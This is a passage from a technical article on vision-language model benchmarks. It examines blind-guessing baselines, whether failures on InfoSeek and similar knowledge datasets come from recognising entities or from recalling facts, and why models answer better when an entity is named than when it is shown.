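| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76% | 0% |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 47% | −3% |

Correcting for chance makes a large difference. BLINK and MathVerse look equally easy to answer blind if one divides the score without images by the score with them, but the model kept only 27% of its above-chance score on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse. Some of these estimates are rough because a small model is not far above chance even with images, and the 95% interval for BLINK is 9% to 45%. Still, the exam-style and mathematical benchmarks clearly depend less on their images than MMStar does, and MMStar's filtering seems to have worked, at least against a model of this size.

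Stronger models also need the images on benchmarks of perception. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions from ten sets that test things like fine detail, spatial relations and negation, and cut each question to two options. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% with the images and 55.2% without them, and GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% and 54.3%. Chance is 50%, so Gemini kept about 12% of its above-chance score and Luna about 11%. None of the 20 models tested scored above 60% without the images. On the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 points when the images were removed.

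These results seem to conflict with the finding by Asadi and colleagues that leading models keep 70–80% of their accuracy without images. This is partly because they used different benchmarks, including three medical ones and two based on video lectures or other videos. They also didn't correct for chance. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 48%, compared with 76% with them. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy but 45% of its above-chance score, taking chance as 25%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures are 55% and 35%. These are still high for a benchmark whose makers had removed the questions that earlier text-only models could answer, though such a filter can miss questions that newer models can answer without images.

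Asadi and colleagues propose filtering again, by removing every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions, so many of the discarded questions probably needed their images. On the remaining questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by only 1.1 points, or about five questions. Lucky guesses may also explain some of the results in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which found 2,190 of 4,751 questions that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image.

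### Looking, but not closely

Models can fail a benchmark without the images yet need very little visual information to do well on it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks, including POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. Without an image, all seven models fell to near chance. But when the researchers randomly discarded 75% of the visual tokens, two models lost only about 3% on POPE and two others showed no steady decline.

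Lan and colleagues then altered the objects themselves. When they blacked out the exact pixels of an object that a POPE question asked about, the models still answered that it was there in 67% to 94% of cases. The object's outline remained visible, which may explain some of these answers. But it can't explain why six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time when the object was replaced with an unrelated one. The models seem to have recognized the rest of the scene, not the object in the question, much as someone who sees a baseball field might assume that there is a glove in the picture.

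Pairs like those in VQAv2 are a better check on this, provided that a model must answer correctly for both images to score. Ye and colleagues built 600 pairs of coordinate plots in which the question, about a named point, stays the same and one detail of the plot changes the answer. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer will give the same answer for both plots and score zero. Two other open models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-9B, scored zero without the images, although they had kept about three quarters and half of their accuracy, respectively, on ordinary open-ended questions. With the images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for both plots in 45.5% of the pairs.

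## What happens to scores when the answer is not in the picture?

Few VQAv2 questions require a fact that the photograph doesn't show. On questions that do require one, the same models score much lower. PaLI-X, a large vision-language model that Google built in 2023, scored 86.1% on VQAv2 but 66.1% on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. It scored 22.1% and 10.8% on the two parts of InfoSeek, whose questions require facts about specific landmarks, animals and objects. So a high VQAv2 score doesn't show that a model can answer such questions. But the low InfoSeek scores don't prove that PaLI-X lacked the facts, because InfoSeek also requires much finer recognition.

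### Knowledge that most people already have

Chen and colleagues built InfoSeek because they thought the existing knowledge datasets tested either the wrong kind of knowledge, as OK-VQA did, or too little vision. To build OK-VQA, Marino and colleagues selected questions that required outside knowledge, then discarded many with overused answers, such as "winter" for "What season is it?" and a photograph of snow. That left 14,055 questions. A model that read only the questions scored 14.9%, and the best system they tested in 2019 scored 27.8%. The winner of the 2018 VQA challenge had reached about 72% on ordinary VQA questions.

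One OK-VQA question asks which American president is associated with the stuffed animal in the picture. A model has to recognise a teddy bear but doesn't have to identify a specific one, and many adults know the connection to Theodore Roosevelt.

Chen and colleagues measured how common such questions are by having five adults sort 500 random OK-VQA questions, 100 each. The adults could answer 50.8% by looking at the image and another 20% without looking at it, such as a question asking how many chromosomes humans have. They needed a search engine for the remaining 29.2%. The question about which day people go to church also comes from OK-VQA.

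Chen and colleagues list the 29.2% as the share of OK-VQA questions that "require knowledge", which defines knowledge too strictly. Answering that a church holds services on Sundays also takes knowledge, because no photograph of the church shows it, even if nobody has to look it up. The survey measured how obscure the knowledge is. By that measure, OK-VQA mostly tests commonsense knowledge, and at most three in ten of its questions test encyclopedic knowledge.

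### Obscure facts that the wording gives away

ViQuAE had the opposite problem. *ViQuAE, a Dataset for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering about Named Entities* (Lerner, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) describes how the dataset was built from TriviaQA, a large set of written trivia questions. Software replaced the name of a person or thing with a phrase like "this man" and attached a picture. The facts are obscure enough that, according to Chen and colleagues, 95.2% of ViQuAE questions require knowledge.

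Trivia questions often contain enough clues to be answered without a picture. One question, about the country where Bonar Law was born, describes him as the only prime minister born outside the UK. A well-read person could answer it even with his name removed. Lerner and colleagues reviewed 5,700 questions by hand and discarded 2,000, mostly because the wording gave too much away or no suitable picture existed. They edited more than half of the 3,700 they kept. When at least three of them checked the same 103 questions, their agreement on which to discard was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

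Many questions could still be answered without the image, including "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?" Chen and colleagues gave the test questions, without the images, to PaLM, a text-only Google model with 540 billion parameters. It scored 31.5%, while the best published system with access to the images had scored 22.1%.

That comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the 22.1% came from a far smaller language model that picked answers out of retrieved Wikipedia passages. A fairer test is to add the images to one system and see what changes. When Lerner and colleagues searched Wikipedia using only the question, at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer for 61.2% of questions. Adding the image to the search raised this to 65.7%. For "This art museum is in which Russian city?", one text-only search found Saint Petersburg even though nothing in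 the question identified the museum as the Hermitage.

Images matter more to ViQuAE scores than the PaLM result suggests. In November 2026 Min and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 55.9% with images when another language model judged the answers. Most of the errors they studied began with a misidentified entity. The 95.2% figure contradicts *Wiki-R1* (Ning, Qiu and He, 2026), which groups ViQuAE with OK-VQA as a dataset of commonsense questions. ViQuAE's weakness is that the wording of its questions often identifies the entity.

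### How Chen and colleagues collected InfoSeek

InfoSeek's questions were meant to require both the image and an obscure fact. Its images come from nine existing recognition and retrieval datasets that link each picture to a Wikipedia article. People wrote one set of questions, and software generated the other.

For the human-written part, writers saw pictures of an entity, a description of about 15 words and the section headings of its Wikipedia article, but not the article itself. They wrote three to five questions about things they were curious to know, and could not ask yes/no questions or questions about visible attributes such as colour. Other people then looked for a short answer in the article, and Chen and colleagues dropped the questions it didn't answer. A writer who doesn't know the answer can't easily slip clues to it into the question, as trivia writers do. This part has 8,931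 questions about 806 entities.

The other part has 1.35 million questions about 11,481 entities. It draws on Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dominus Flevit, architect, Antonio Barluzzi). For each of 300 relations, people wrote one or two templates, such as "Who designed this ___?", with a gap for the kind of thing in the picture. Software filled the gaps and attached the images. The resulting questions cover facts such as the cruising speed of an aircraft (828 km/h) and the weight of a small bird (4.3 grams). One of them, "What is the closest parent taxonomy of this insect?", uses wording that few people would choose.

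Chen and colleagues kept a generated question only if its answer appeared in the entity's Wikipedia article. They then reduced the share of the most common relations and answers. As a result, always giving the most common answer for a question's opening words scores 3.2% on these questions, while a similar strategy scores 32.1% on VQAv2.

*Cross-modal Retrieval for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes InfoSeek as aiming for a larger size and less textual bias than ViQuAE. PaLM's scores without images suggest that InfoSeek did reduce this bias. PaLM scored 5.6% on the human part of InfoSeek and 31.5% on ViQuAE, although nearly the same share of questions in both datasets requires knowledge (95.6% for InfoSeek).

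### Held-out questions and held-out entities

A model that trains on a million questions about landmarks and animals could memorise the answers, so Chen and colleagues test models on two groups of questions missing from the training set. In the unseen-question split, the training set covers the entity but not the fact. For example, a model might train on a question about when Dominus Flevit was built, then be asked to name its architect. In the unseen-entity split, the training set has no questions about the entity at all.

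PaLI-X scored 23.5% on unseen questions and 20.8% on unseen entities. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two,

2 × 23.5 × 20.8 / (23.5 + 20.8) = 22.1.

An ordinary average would be almost the same here. The harmonic mean is noticeably lower when a model does much worse on one split than on the other. PaLI-17B, a smaller model from the same family, scored 13.3% and 5.9% on the two splits of the human part, so its harmonic mean is 8.2%, while its ordinary average is 9.6%.

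About half of PaLI-X's 2.7-point gap may come from the unseen-entity questions being harder, rather than from the benefit of having trained on the entity. PaLM, which was given no images and had no InfoSeek training beyond five examples in its prompt, also scored higher on the unseen questions (5.1%) than on the unseen-entity questions (3.7%).

Researchers still use this scheme but don't always calculate the scores the same way. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes the score on each split as the average of the scores for text, number and date questions. On the unseen-question part of the validation set, PaLI-X scored 30.0%, 16.1% and 7.7% on these types. Their plain average is 17.9%, but Chen and colleagues report 25.8%, which comes from weighting every question equally. Anyone comparing InfoSeek scores across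 papers has to check for such differences. Later papers also often report scores on the validation set, where PaLI-X got 24.0% overall instead of 22.1%.

### The same models on three datasets

Chen and colleagues tested several models closed-book, meaning that the models had to answer from what they had stored in their parameters, without retrieval or search. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | Sees the image | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | InfoSeek, Wikidata part | InfoSeek, human part |
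|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | No | 43.0 | 23.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| BLIP2 | Yes | 82.3 | 54.7 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| PaLI-17B | Yes | 84.6 | 64.8 | 18.1 | 8.2 |
| PaLI-X | Yes | 86.1 | 66.1 | 22.1 | 10.8 |

Some of the drop from left to right comes from questions getting harder to guess. One can allow for this by asking what share of the questions that PaLM missed PaLI-X could answer, assuming that it also got right everything that PaLM did:

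(score with image − blind score) / (100 − blind score).

This gives 76% for VQAv2, 56% for OK-VQA, 19% for the Wikidata part of InfoSeek and 6% for the human part. The figures are rough because PaLM and PaLI-X are different models, but guessing can't account for most of the drop.

Scores are lowest on the human part of InfoSeek, where PaLM gets more than half of PaLI-X's score without the images. Numerical questions are probably one reason. InfoSeek accepts a number within 10% of the right one, so a sensible guess at a bird's length has a fair chance of being accepted. On numerical questions in the unseen-question validation split of the Wikidata part, PaLM scored 11.4% without images, while BLIP2 scored 5.8% with them.

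Another reason PaLI-X scores lower on the human questions is that 27% of them ask for dates, which it is bad at, compared with only 5% of the Wikidata questions. But reweighting its validation scores by question type to match the human mix lowers the overall score only from 25.8% to about 20%, still above the 12.9% it actually scored on the human part's unseen questions. The rest of the gap may come from the training, which used only the templated questions, and from the scoring, which accepts an average of 2.4 answers per human text question and 4.5 per Wikidata one.

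Chen and colleagues also photographed 30 things themselves, so the pictures could not have been in any model's training data. PaLI-X correctly answered 38.9% of 90 questions about them, and PaLI-17B 22.2%. The things they photographed may be easier than those in InfoSeek, but the results at least suggest that the models weren't relying on images from their training data.

### How well do VQAv2 scores predict InfoSeek scores?

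They don't predict the level. Knowing that a model gets 86% on VQAv2 would not lead anyone to expect 22% or 11% on InfoSeek.

BLIP2, PaLI-17B and PaLI-X rank in the same order on VQAv2, OK-VQA and the Wikidata part of InfoSeek, so whatever makes a model better at one may help with the others. On the human part of InfoSeek, though, BLIP2 beats PaLI-17B. Three models are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. The sizes of the gaps also differ a lot. PaLI-X beats BLIP2 by less than 4 points on VQAv2, but its score on the Wikidata part is more than 50% higher than BLIP2's.

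Training on VQAv2-style questions may even lower scores when the answer is not in the picture. InstructBLIP is BLIP2 with further training on a mix of datasets that includes VQAv2. Before any training on InfoSeek, it scored 7.4% on the Wikidata part, compared with BLIP2's 11.3%. It tended to give vaguer answers, such as "architect" when asked who designed a bridge.

### Differences in scoring and training

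The columns of the table are scored slightly differently. An answer gets full marks on VQAv2 if three out of ten people gave it. OK-VQA has five people's answers per question and counts each twice, so two people are enough. InfoSeek requires a text answer to match one of the accepted answers exactly but allows some error in dates and numbers, so a model that dates Dominus Flevit to 1954 instead of 1955 still gets full marks. Since InfoSeek is stricter in some ways and more lenient in others, scoring is unlikely to explain a drop of 64 points.

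Training probably matters more. The researchers fine-tuned PaLI-X separately for each dataset, training it further on that dataset's own examples. VQAv2's training and test photographs come from the same collection, and the same few thousand answers keep recurring, so fine-tuning shows a model most of the answers it will need. InfoSeek is deliberately split so that the training examples leave out the facts needed for the test.

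Small images may also have lowered PaLI-X's score. Chen, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), who introduced the model in *PaLI-X*, report a similar InfoSeek score of 21.8%. They followed InfoSeek's standard setting and shrank the images to 224 × 224 pixels, although they had trained the model on images of up to 756 × 756. A small image is enough to show that a building is a church, but it may lose the details that distinguish one church from another.

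### Scores since 2023

Newer models do better on InfoSeek, but they still score far lower on it than on OK-VQA. In *DeepMMSearch-R1*, Narayan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models without search on both datasets. GPT-4o scored 72.0% on OK-VQA and 36.0% on InfoSeek, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 63.1% and 26.4%. These gaps of 36 and about 37 points are smaller than the 44-point gap for PaLI-X on the Wikidata part. Narayan and colleagues also note that OK-VQA needs little or no search, which fits the survey by Chen and colleagues.

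Narayan and colleagues' results do not establish that a model with 7 billion parameters had overtaken PaLI-X, which has 55 billion, because the team used a sample of 2,000 InfoSeek questions and had a language model judge the answers. A correct answer in unexpected wording could therefore still count, whereas with exact matching a model can lose points for format alone. *Recurrence Meets Transformers for Universal Multimodal Retrieval* (2025) describes putting three worked examples in the prompt to show models how to phrase their answers. Even so, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, scored only 9.5% on the validation set without retrieval.

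Retrieval raises the scores further. Ning and colleagues trained a model to answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages. In March 2026, it reached 44.1% on a sample of 1,000 validation questions, up from a previous best of 40.1%. That is twice PaLI-X's closed-book score, but it doesn't measure what the model has stored, because the model can look up facts.

### Two ways to score 22%

InfoSeek's questions differ from VQAv2's in two ways. They depend on more obscure facts, and they require the model to name a particular church, for example, rather than just notice that there is one. Either difference could lower the score.

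Marino and colleagues tried to separate recognition from knowledge in OK-VQA in 2019 by giving one model better and better image-recognition networks. Its score rose only from 23.6% to 26.4%, and they concluded that the difficulty lay in finding and using the knowledge. That conclusion is reasonable for OK-VQA, where recognising a broad category, such as a teddy bear, is usually enough. It wouldn't carry over to InfoSeek, because these networks typically learn roughly 1,000 broad categories of object, and even the best could not be expected to identify the church Dominus Flevit.

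A low InfoSeek score can come from weak recognition or weak knowledge, and the score alone doesn't show which. In the accuracy formula introduced earlier, a = r·k + (1 − r)·g, PaLM's 4.3% can serve as a rough value for g, the chance of being right without recognising the entity. A model that recognises 25% of the entities (r) and answers correctly on 76% of those (k) then scores about 22%, as does a model that recognises 75% and answers correctly on 28% of those.

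## When a model fails on InfoSeek, is it failing to recognise or failing to know?

A model that fails on InfoSeek usually fails either to recognise the entity or to know the fact about it, and the balance has changed since 2023. That year Chen and colleagues built a system that named the right entity for 22.2% of InfoSeek questions. When they gave it the correct entity, its score on the human-written questions rose from 18.2% to 45.6%. Recognition was therefore probably the larger obstacle, though more than half of the answers were still wrong. The best systems of 2026 identify about two thirds of the entities, and a large share of their mistakes come after that step.

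### Splitting the task in two

PaLI-X answers directly from the image and question, which makes it hard to tell where it went wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore also built systems with two separate stages.

The first stage does the entity recognition using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) so that related images and texts get similar numbers. The system compares the embeddings of the image and question with those of the titles and images of 100,000 Wikipedia entries, and picks the five closest entries.

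The second stage answers the question without seeing the image. In one version, PaLM receives a prompt along the lines of "This is Dominus Flevit Church. Who designed this building?" and answers from memory. In the other, a much smaller model called Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) reads the first 20 passages of each candidate's article, 100 passages in all, and writes an answer. These are the scores in percent:

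| System | Where the facts come from | Wikidata part | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI-X, closed-book | Memory | 22.1 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, then PaLM | Memory | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| CLIP, then FiD | Wikipedia articles | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Correct entity, then FiD | Wikipedia articles | 52.0 | 45.6 |

The last row is an oracle test in which FiD receives the entity's article as well as its name. It therefore measures how often FiD can find the answer in the right article. It doesn't show whether any model has the fact stored.

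The task behind the 22.2% entity accuracy is hard. *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (Hu, Luan and colleagues, 2023) introduced OVEN, the recognition task that InfoSeek builds on. A model receives an image and a question such as "What is the model of this aircraft?" and has to pick one of about 6 million Wikipedia entries. On questions checked by hand, the CLIP-based method that Chen and colleagues later used scored 12.4%, and PaLI-17B scored 31.6%. People with search engines scored 77.7% on a sample of 100, and took more than four minutes per question.

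Many of the models' errors were near misses. PaLI-17B mistook an ATR 42, a small airliner, for a different airliner. It called a hoary comma a "butterfly", which is true but too general to find the right article. Identifying the subject of an image is easier in InfoSeek, which has a pool of 100,000 entries, than in OVEN, which has 6 million. Hu and colleagues found that the CLIP-based method became steadily less accurate as they enlarged the pool.

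### How much would perfect recognition have helped?

The accuracy formula, a = r·k + (1 − r)·g, can now be filled in for the human-written questions. The system with FiD recognised the entity 22.2% of the time (r = 0.222) and scored 18.2% overall (a = 0.182). With the right article, FiD answered 45.6% correctly (k = 0.456). The chance of being right without recognising the entity is then

g = (a − r·k) / (1 − r) = (0.182 − 0.101) / 0.778 ≈ 0.10.

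Perfect recognition would raise the score to 45.6%. If recognition stayed the same but FiD correctly answered every question about the entities it recognised, the score would be 0.222 + 0.778 × 0.10, or about 30%. Raising the recognition rate by 10 percentage points would add 3.5 points to the score, while raising accuracy on recognised entities by the same amount would add 2.2. On the Wikidata part, accuracy on unrecognised entities is almost the same, and the corresponding maximum scores are 52% with perfect recognition and 30% with perfect answers about recognised entities.

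The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because CLIP passes five candidates to FiD. FiD can answer correctly even when the right entity was CLIP's second or fifth choice, but the formula treats those answers as if FiD never had the right article. In *Beyond Visual Similarity*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an off-the-shelf CLIP model of the same size on InfoSeek. It ranked the right entity first for 22.5% of questions and in the top five for 40.4%. If the 2023 system was similar, FiD had the right article for about 40% of the questions, and perfect reading would have raised the score to at least 40%. Recognition would still have the larger effect, but only by a few points.

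If the entities that CLIP recognises are also easier to answer questions about, k is above 0.456 for those entities and g is below 0.10. This would not affect the 45.6%, which Chen and colleagues measured directly, and it would slightly lower the 30%. (They also report a single figure for entity accuracy, so r may differ between the two parts of InfoSeek.)

InfoSeek scores in 2023 probably depended more on recognition than on finding the fact. But even with perfect recognition, 54% of the human-written questions and 48% of the Wikidata ones would still have been answered wrong. Not all of these errors reflect missing knowledge, because FiD was a small model, the scoring required exact wording for text answers, and some of InfoSeek's reference answers are wrong.

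### Dates, quantities and obscure places

Chen and colleagues also broke the scores down by type of answer, for validation questions from the Wikidata part about entities in the training set:

| System | Dates | Numbers | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI-X, closed-book | 7.7 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
| CLIP, then PaLM | 12.5 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| CLIP, then FiD | 12.3 | 23.4 | 23.9 |

All three systems did badly on dates, even though InfoSeek accepts an answer that is a year off. The two-stage systems did better than PaLI-X on dates and numbers but worse on text answers, which make up almost three quarters of the Wikidata part.

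The two-stage systems beat PaLI-X on the human part, and its larger share of date questions explains only some of their lead. Reweighting the scores above to match the human part's mix of question types puts all three systems at 20% to 21%, which removes PaLI-X's lead but doesn't put the others ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who write their own questions ask for rarer details, which are hard to memorise. This fits the results on the human part, where FiD beat PaLM on dates (21.5% to 14.6%) and numbers (25.6% to 21.3%) because it could read the article.

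Chen and colleagues grouped the entities by how many people view their Wikipedia pages. As expected, the two-stage systems did better on the popular entities. More surprisingly, PaLI-17B beat them by a wide margin on the least popular ones, particularly on questions about geography.

PaLI-17B probably wasn't naming these entities. When Hu and colleagues tested naming alone, PaLI-17B was clearly better than the CLIP-based method on entities with more than 5,000 page views a month, but no better, and sometimes worse, on those with fewer than 2,500. More likely, as Chen and colleagues suggest, it answered from visual clues such as the landscape. A two-stage system can't use those clues after CLIP picks the wrong entry, because its second stage doesn't receive the picture.

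Before training on InfoSeek, BLIP2 correctly named the country where Amberd, a medieval fortress in Armenia, is located 2 times out of 11. After training, it did so 10 times out of 11. The training set did not include Amberd, but it did include other places in Armenia. A model can therefore answer some InfoSeek questions through coarse recognition, even though they were meant to depend on identifying a specific entity.

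### When the name is not enough

InfoSeek's oracle test supplies the entity's name and article together. *Encyclopedic VQA*, a similar dataset from the same year, separates them. Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues combined pictures of plants, animals and landmarks with a knowledge base of 2 million Wikipedia articles. For some questions, they wrote templates such as "Who founded this monastery?", and workers looked up the answer for each monastery. For most of the others, software generated questions from a section of an article, people checked them, and PaLM replaced the entity's name with a phrase like "this church". The dataset has 221,000 question-answer pairs, most of them with several images, for a total of about a million examples.

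About 22,000 of the pairs, or 10%, are two-hop questions. One, about a picture of a lion, asks for the population size of the pictured animal's main competitor for food. A model has to recognise the lion, find out that its main competitor is the spotted hyena, and then look up how many hyenas there are.

On single-hop questions, Mensink and colleagues gave PaLI and PaLM more and more help. PaLI saw the image throughout and PaLM never did. The scores are in percent:

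| Help given | PaLI | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 19.7 |
| Entity's name | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| Entity's whole article | 29.7 | 78.4 |
| Section with the answer | 48.8 | 87.0 |

Giving PaLM the entity's name raised its score by 11 points, and giving it the entity's Wikipedia article raised it by another 47. For a model working from memory in 2023, not knowing the fact was a much bigger problem than not recognising the entity. Recognition looked more important in the InfoSeek calculation because Wikipedia supplied the facts, and recognising an entity helps a system far more when it can look up the article.

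Mensink and colleagues also built a working prototype, which used Google Lens, an image search service, to find the article, and PaLM to answer. It scored 48.0% when PaLM read the whole article and 48.8% when it read only the sections that PaLM had judged relevant. (On two-hop questions, the second version scored 22.8%.)

The dataset records which article holds each answer, so this experiment measures k and g directly. Google Lens found the right article for 47.4% of the questions (r). Given the whole article, PaLM answered 77.7% of questions correctly when the article was right (k) and 21.2% when it was wrong (g). The difference, k − g, is 0.565, which is a little more than r, so this system's score also depended slightly more on recognition.

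PaLM scored 77.7% on the entities that Google Lens recognised and 78.4% when it had the right article for every entity. On this dataset at least, questions about recognisable entities were no easier to answer, which eases one of the doubts about the InfoSeek calculation.

### Why is the ceiling 87% on one dataset and about 50% on the other?

Much of the difference comes from the model that reads the evidence. With the section containing the answer, PaLM scored 87.0% and PaLI only 48.8%, which is close to FiD's 45.6% and 52.0% on InfoSeek. FiD has 660 million parameters, compared with PaLM's 540 billion in the InfoSeek experiments. (Mensink and colleagues used a later PaLM model.)

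PaLM was also given a section known to contain the answer, which is easier to use than a whole article. Its score fell to 78.4% when it had to read the article instead. FiD read only the beginning of each article, so it may sometimes have missed the relevant passage.

Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek also score answers differently. Mensink and colleagues used a language model, BEM, to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, while InfoSeek requires text answers to match exactly. The questions differ too. Software wrote most of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions by turning sentences from an article into questions, so the answer tends to be easy to find in the article. InfoSeek's Wikidata answers come from a separate database, and its human question writers had not read the articles. The gap between the two ceilings is therefore poor evidence that InfoSeek requires more knowledge.

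### Better recognition since 2023

The best systems on InfoSeek still search Wikipedia for the entity and then read about it. Researchers now usually report how often the right entity's article comes first in the search results, a measure called Recall@1.

Several recent systems try to improve the search:

- Xu and colleagues replaced CLIP with a retriever built from a vision-language model. CLIP tends to match pictures that look alike, so a raven may bring up other black birds. They trained the new retriever using another model's judgments of whether two pictures show the same entity.
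- Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *UniHEAR*, run two searches, one comparing the image with pictures in Wikipedia and the other comparing it with summaries of the articles. A small model then reorders the combined results.
- *WikiSeeker* (2026) describes a model that looks at the image and adds details to the question before the search. It learned which additions help by getting a reward when the right entity moved up the results.

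The table compares their scores on InfoSeek's validation set with those of two systems from 2025, OMGM and ReAG. All of them use a knowledge base of about 100,000 articles.

| System | Recall@1 | InfoSeek score |
|---|---|---|
| OMGM | 64.0 | 43.5 |
| ReAG | not reported | 47.2 |
| *WikiSeeker* | 67.0 | 44.7 |
| Luo and colleagues, with a trained reader | 65.2 | 44.1 |
| OMGM with the retriever from Xu and colleagues | 60.3 before reordering | 50.8 |

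The 50.8% is more than double what the two-stage systems scored in 2023, and recognition accounts for much of the progress. When Xu and colleagues put their retriever into five existing systems and changed nothing else, the InfoSeek scores rose by 7.3 to 9.3 points. In *WikiSeeker*, adding details to the question raised the score from 31.7% to 43.5%. Having a model check the retrieved text, and answer from memory if the text wasn't good enough, added about one more point.

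One of the five systems, EchoSight, gives a rough idea of how the balance has shifted. Without reordering, it scored 27.7% with a retriever that put the right entity first for 45.6% of questions, and 36.0% with the new retriever, which put it first for 60.3%. The score rose 8.3 points as recognition rose 14.7 points, so k − g is about 0.56, assuming that k and g stayed the same. Since r is now 0.60, a one-point gain in recognition would raise this system's score about as much as a one-point gain in accuracy on the entities it recognises.

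The figures for *WikiSeeker* show the change without any such assumption. It ranked the right entity first for 67.0% of questions but answered only 44.7% correctly, so for at least 22.3% of questions it ranked the right entity first and still answered wrongly. Those questions make up two fifths of its errors. For the 2023 system with FiD, the formula gives a corresponding share of about 15%.

### Is the rest a failure to read?

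Some of these remaining errors may come from how the answers are worded. *WikiSeeker* compares a text-only reader before and after training on each dataset, with the same search system. Training raised its InfoSeek score from 35.5% to 43.5%, but its Encyclopedic-VQA score only from 53.0% to 53.9%. If the reader had become much better at finding facts, both scores should have risen substantially. It seems more likely that the reader learned how InfoSeek phrases its answers, which matters when the scoring requires an exact match.

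The results from Luo and colleagues suggest the same thing. Their system, which used an untrained reader, scored 37.7% on InfoSeek, while ReAG, which trained the same underlying model, scored 47.2%. On Encyclopedic-VQA, which is scored more leniently, the untrained reader did better, with 53.2% to ReAG's 44.9%.

Better search also has diminishing returns. Luo and colleagues found that a small model scored 18.9% with no articles, 31.6% with the top article from one search, and 37.1% when they combined two searches and reordered the results. Including passages from several likely entities added only 1.5 points.

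### Models without search

Closed-book scores have risen less clearly. Luo and colleagues report 18.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 18.9% for its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the full validation set. Both are below the 24.0% that PaLI-X scored in 2023, but PaLI-X is about seven times as large and had been trained on InfoSeek.

Scores for larger models come from a different procedure. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) reports closed-book results on 2,000 InfoSeek questions, with a language model judging the answers:

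| Model | Closed-book score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.9 |

These figures are uncertain by several points, since GPT-4o scored only 36.0% on a similar test by Narayan and colleagues. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so today's leading models probably do better.

The paper's own system, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to search the web by image and text, scored 55.3% on the same questions. Before this training, the model had the same search tools and used them on 86% of the questions, but scored only 28.3%. It often failed because it chose the wrong kind of search or wrote a poor query.

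None of these scores shows whether closed-book models still struggle more with recognition or with knowledge. The most recent evidence is from ViQuAE, where results published by Min and colleagues in November 2026 imply that supplying the entity's name would have corrected roughly 65% of their four models' errors. In 2023, giving PaLM the name on Encyclopedic-VQA produced a net gain equal to only 14% of its errors.

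Min and colleagues then trained two small models only to name entities, leaving out every entity that appeared in the tests. The models' average scores on three sets of knowledge questions rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points. The gains are small, but the training didn't teach the models any of the facts the questions asked for.

Current models may have memorised more than PaLM had, but the datasets also differ. ViQuAE's questions come from trivia quizzes, whose facts appear in many places online. Encyclopedic-VQA includes more obscure questions, such as how tall a particular species of acacia grows, so a model that recognises the plant may still need to look up the answer.

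## Do models know more about a thing when it is named than when it is shown?

Many models do. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, correctly answered 45% of factual questions about people, landmarks, paintings and logos when the questions named them. When a picture replaced the name, it answered 28% correctly, even though the test included only entities that the model could name from the picture. The gap is much smaller in some later models, and it often shrinks when a model reasons in writing before it answers.

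A model can therefore score low on a knowledge benchmark even when it recognises the entity and has the fact stored, because it may fail to connect the two. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a LLaVA model that correctly dated the legal protection of Stonehenge to 1882 when the question named Stonehenge, but answered 1970 when the question mentioned only "the landmark in the image".

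Researchers isolate this failure by asking the model for the same fact twice, once with the entity's name and once with only its picture, and keeping the cases where the model recognises the entity in the picture.

### One fact, two questions

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PopVQA, a dataset for comparing what models know about an entity when it is named and when it is shown. It has pictures of 15,395 popular entities, nearly two thirds of them celebrities, and at least two questions about each. In the picture version, "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" becomes "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" Cohen and colleagues dropped questions whose answers are visible, such as eye colour. They asked each model to name every entity from its picture, and scored only the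 questions about entities that the model named correctly.

| Model | Entities recognised | Score with picture | Score with name | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (CLIP) | 844 | 21.6 | 37.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (SigLIP) | 660 | 20.1 | 37.7 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 4.3 |

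CLIP and SigLIP are the vision networks in two versions of the same model. Each model has its own set of recognised entities, so scores are comparable only within a row.

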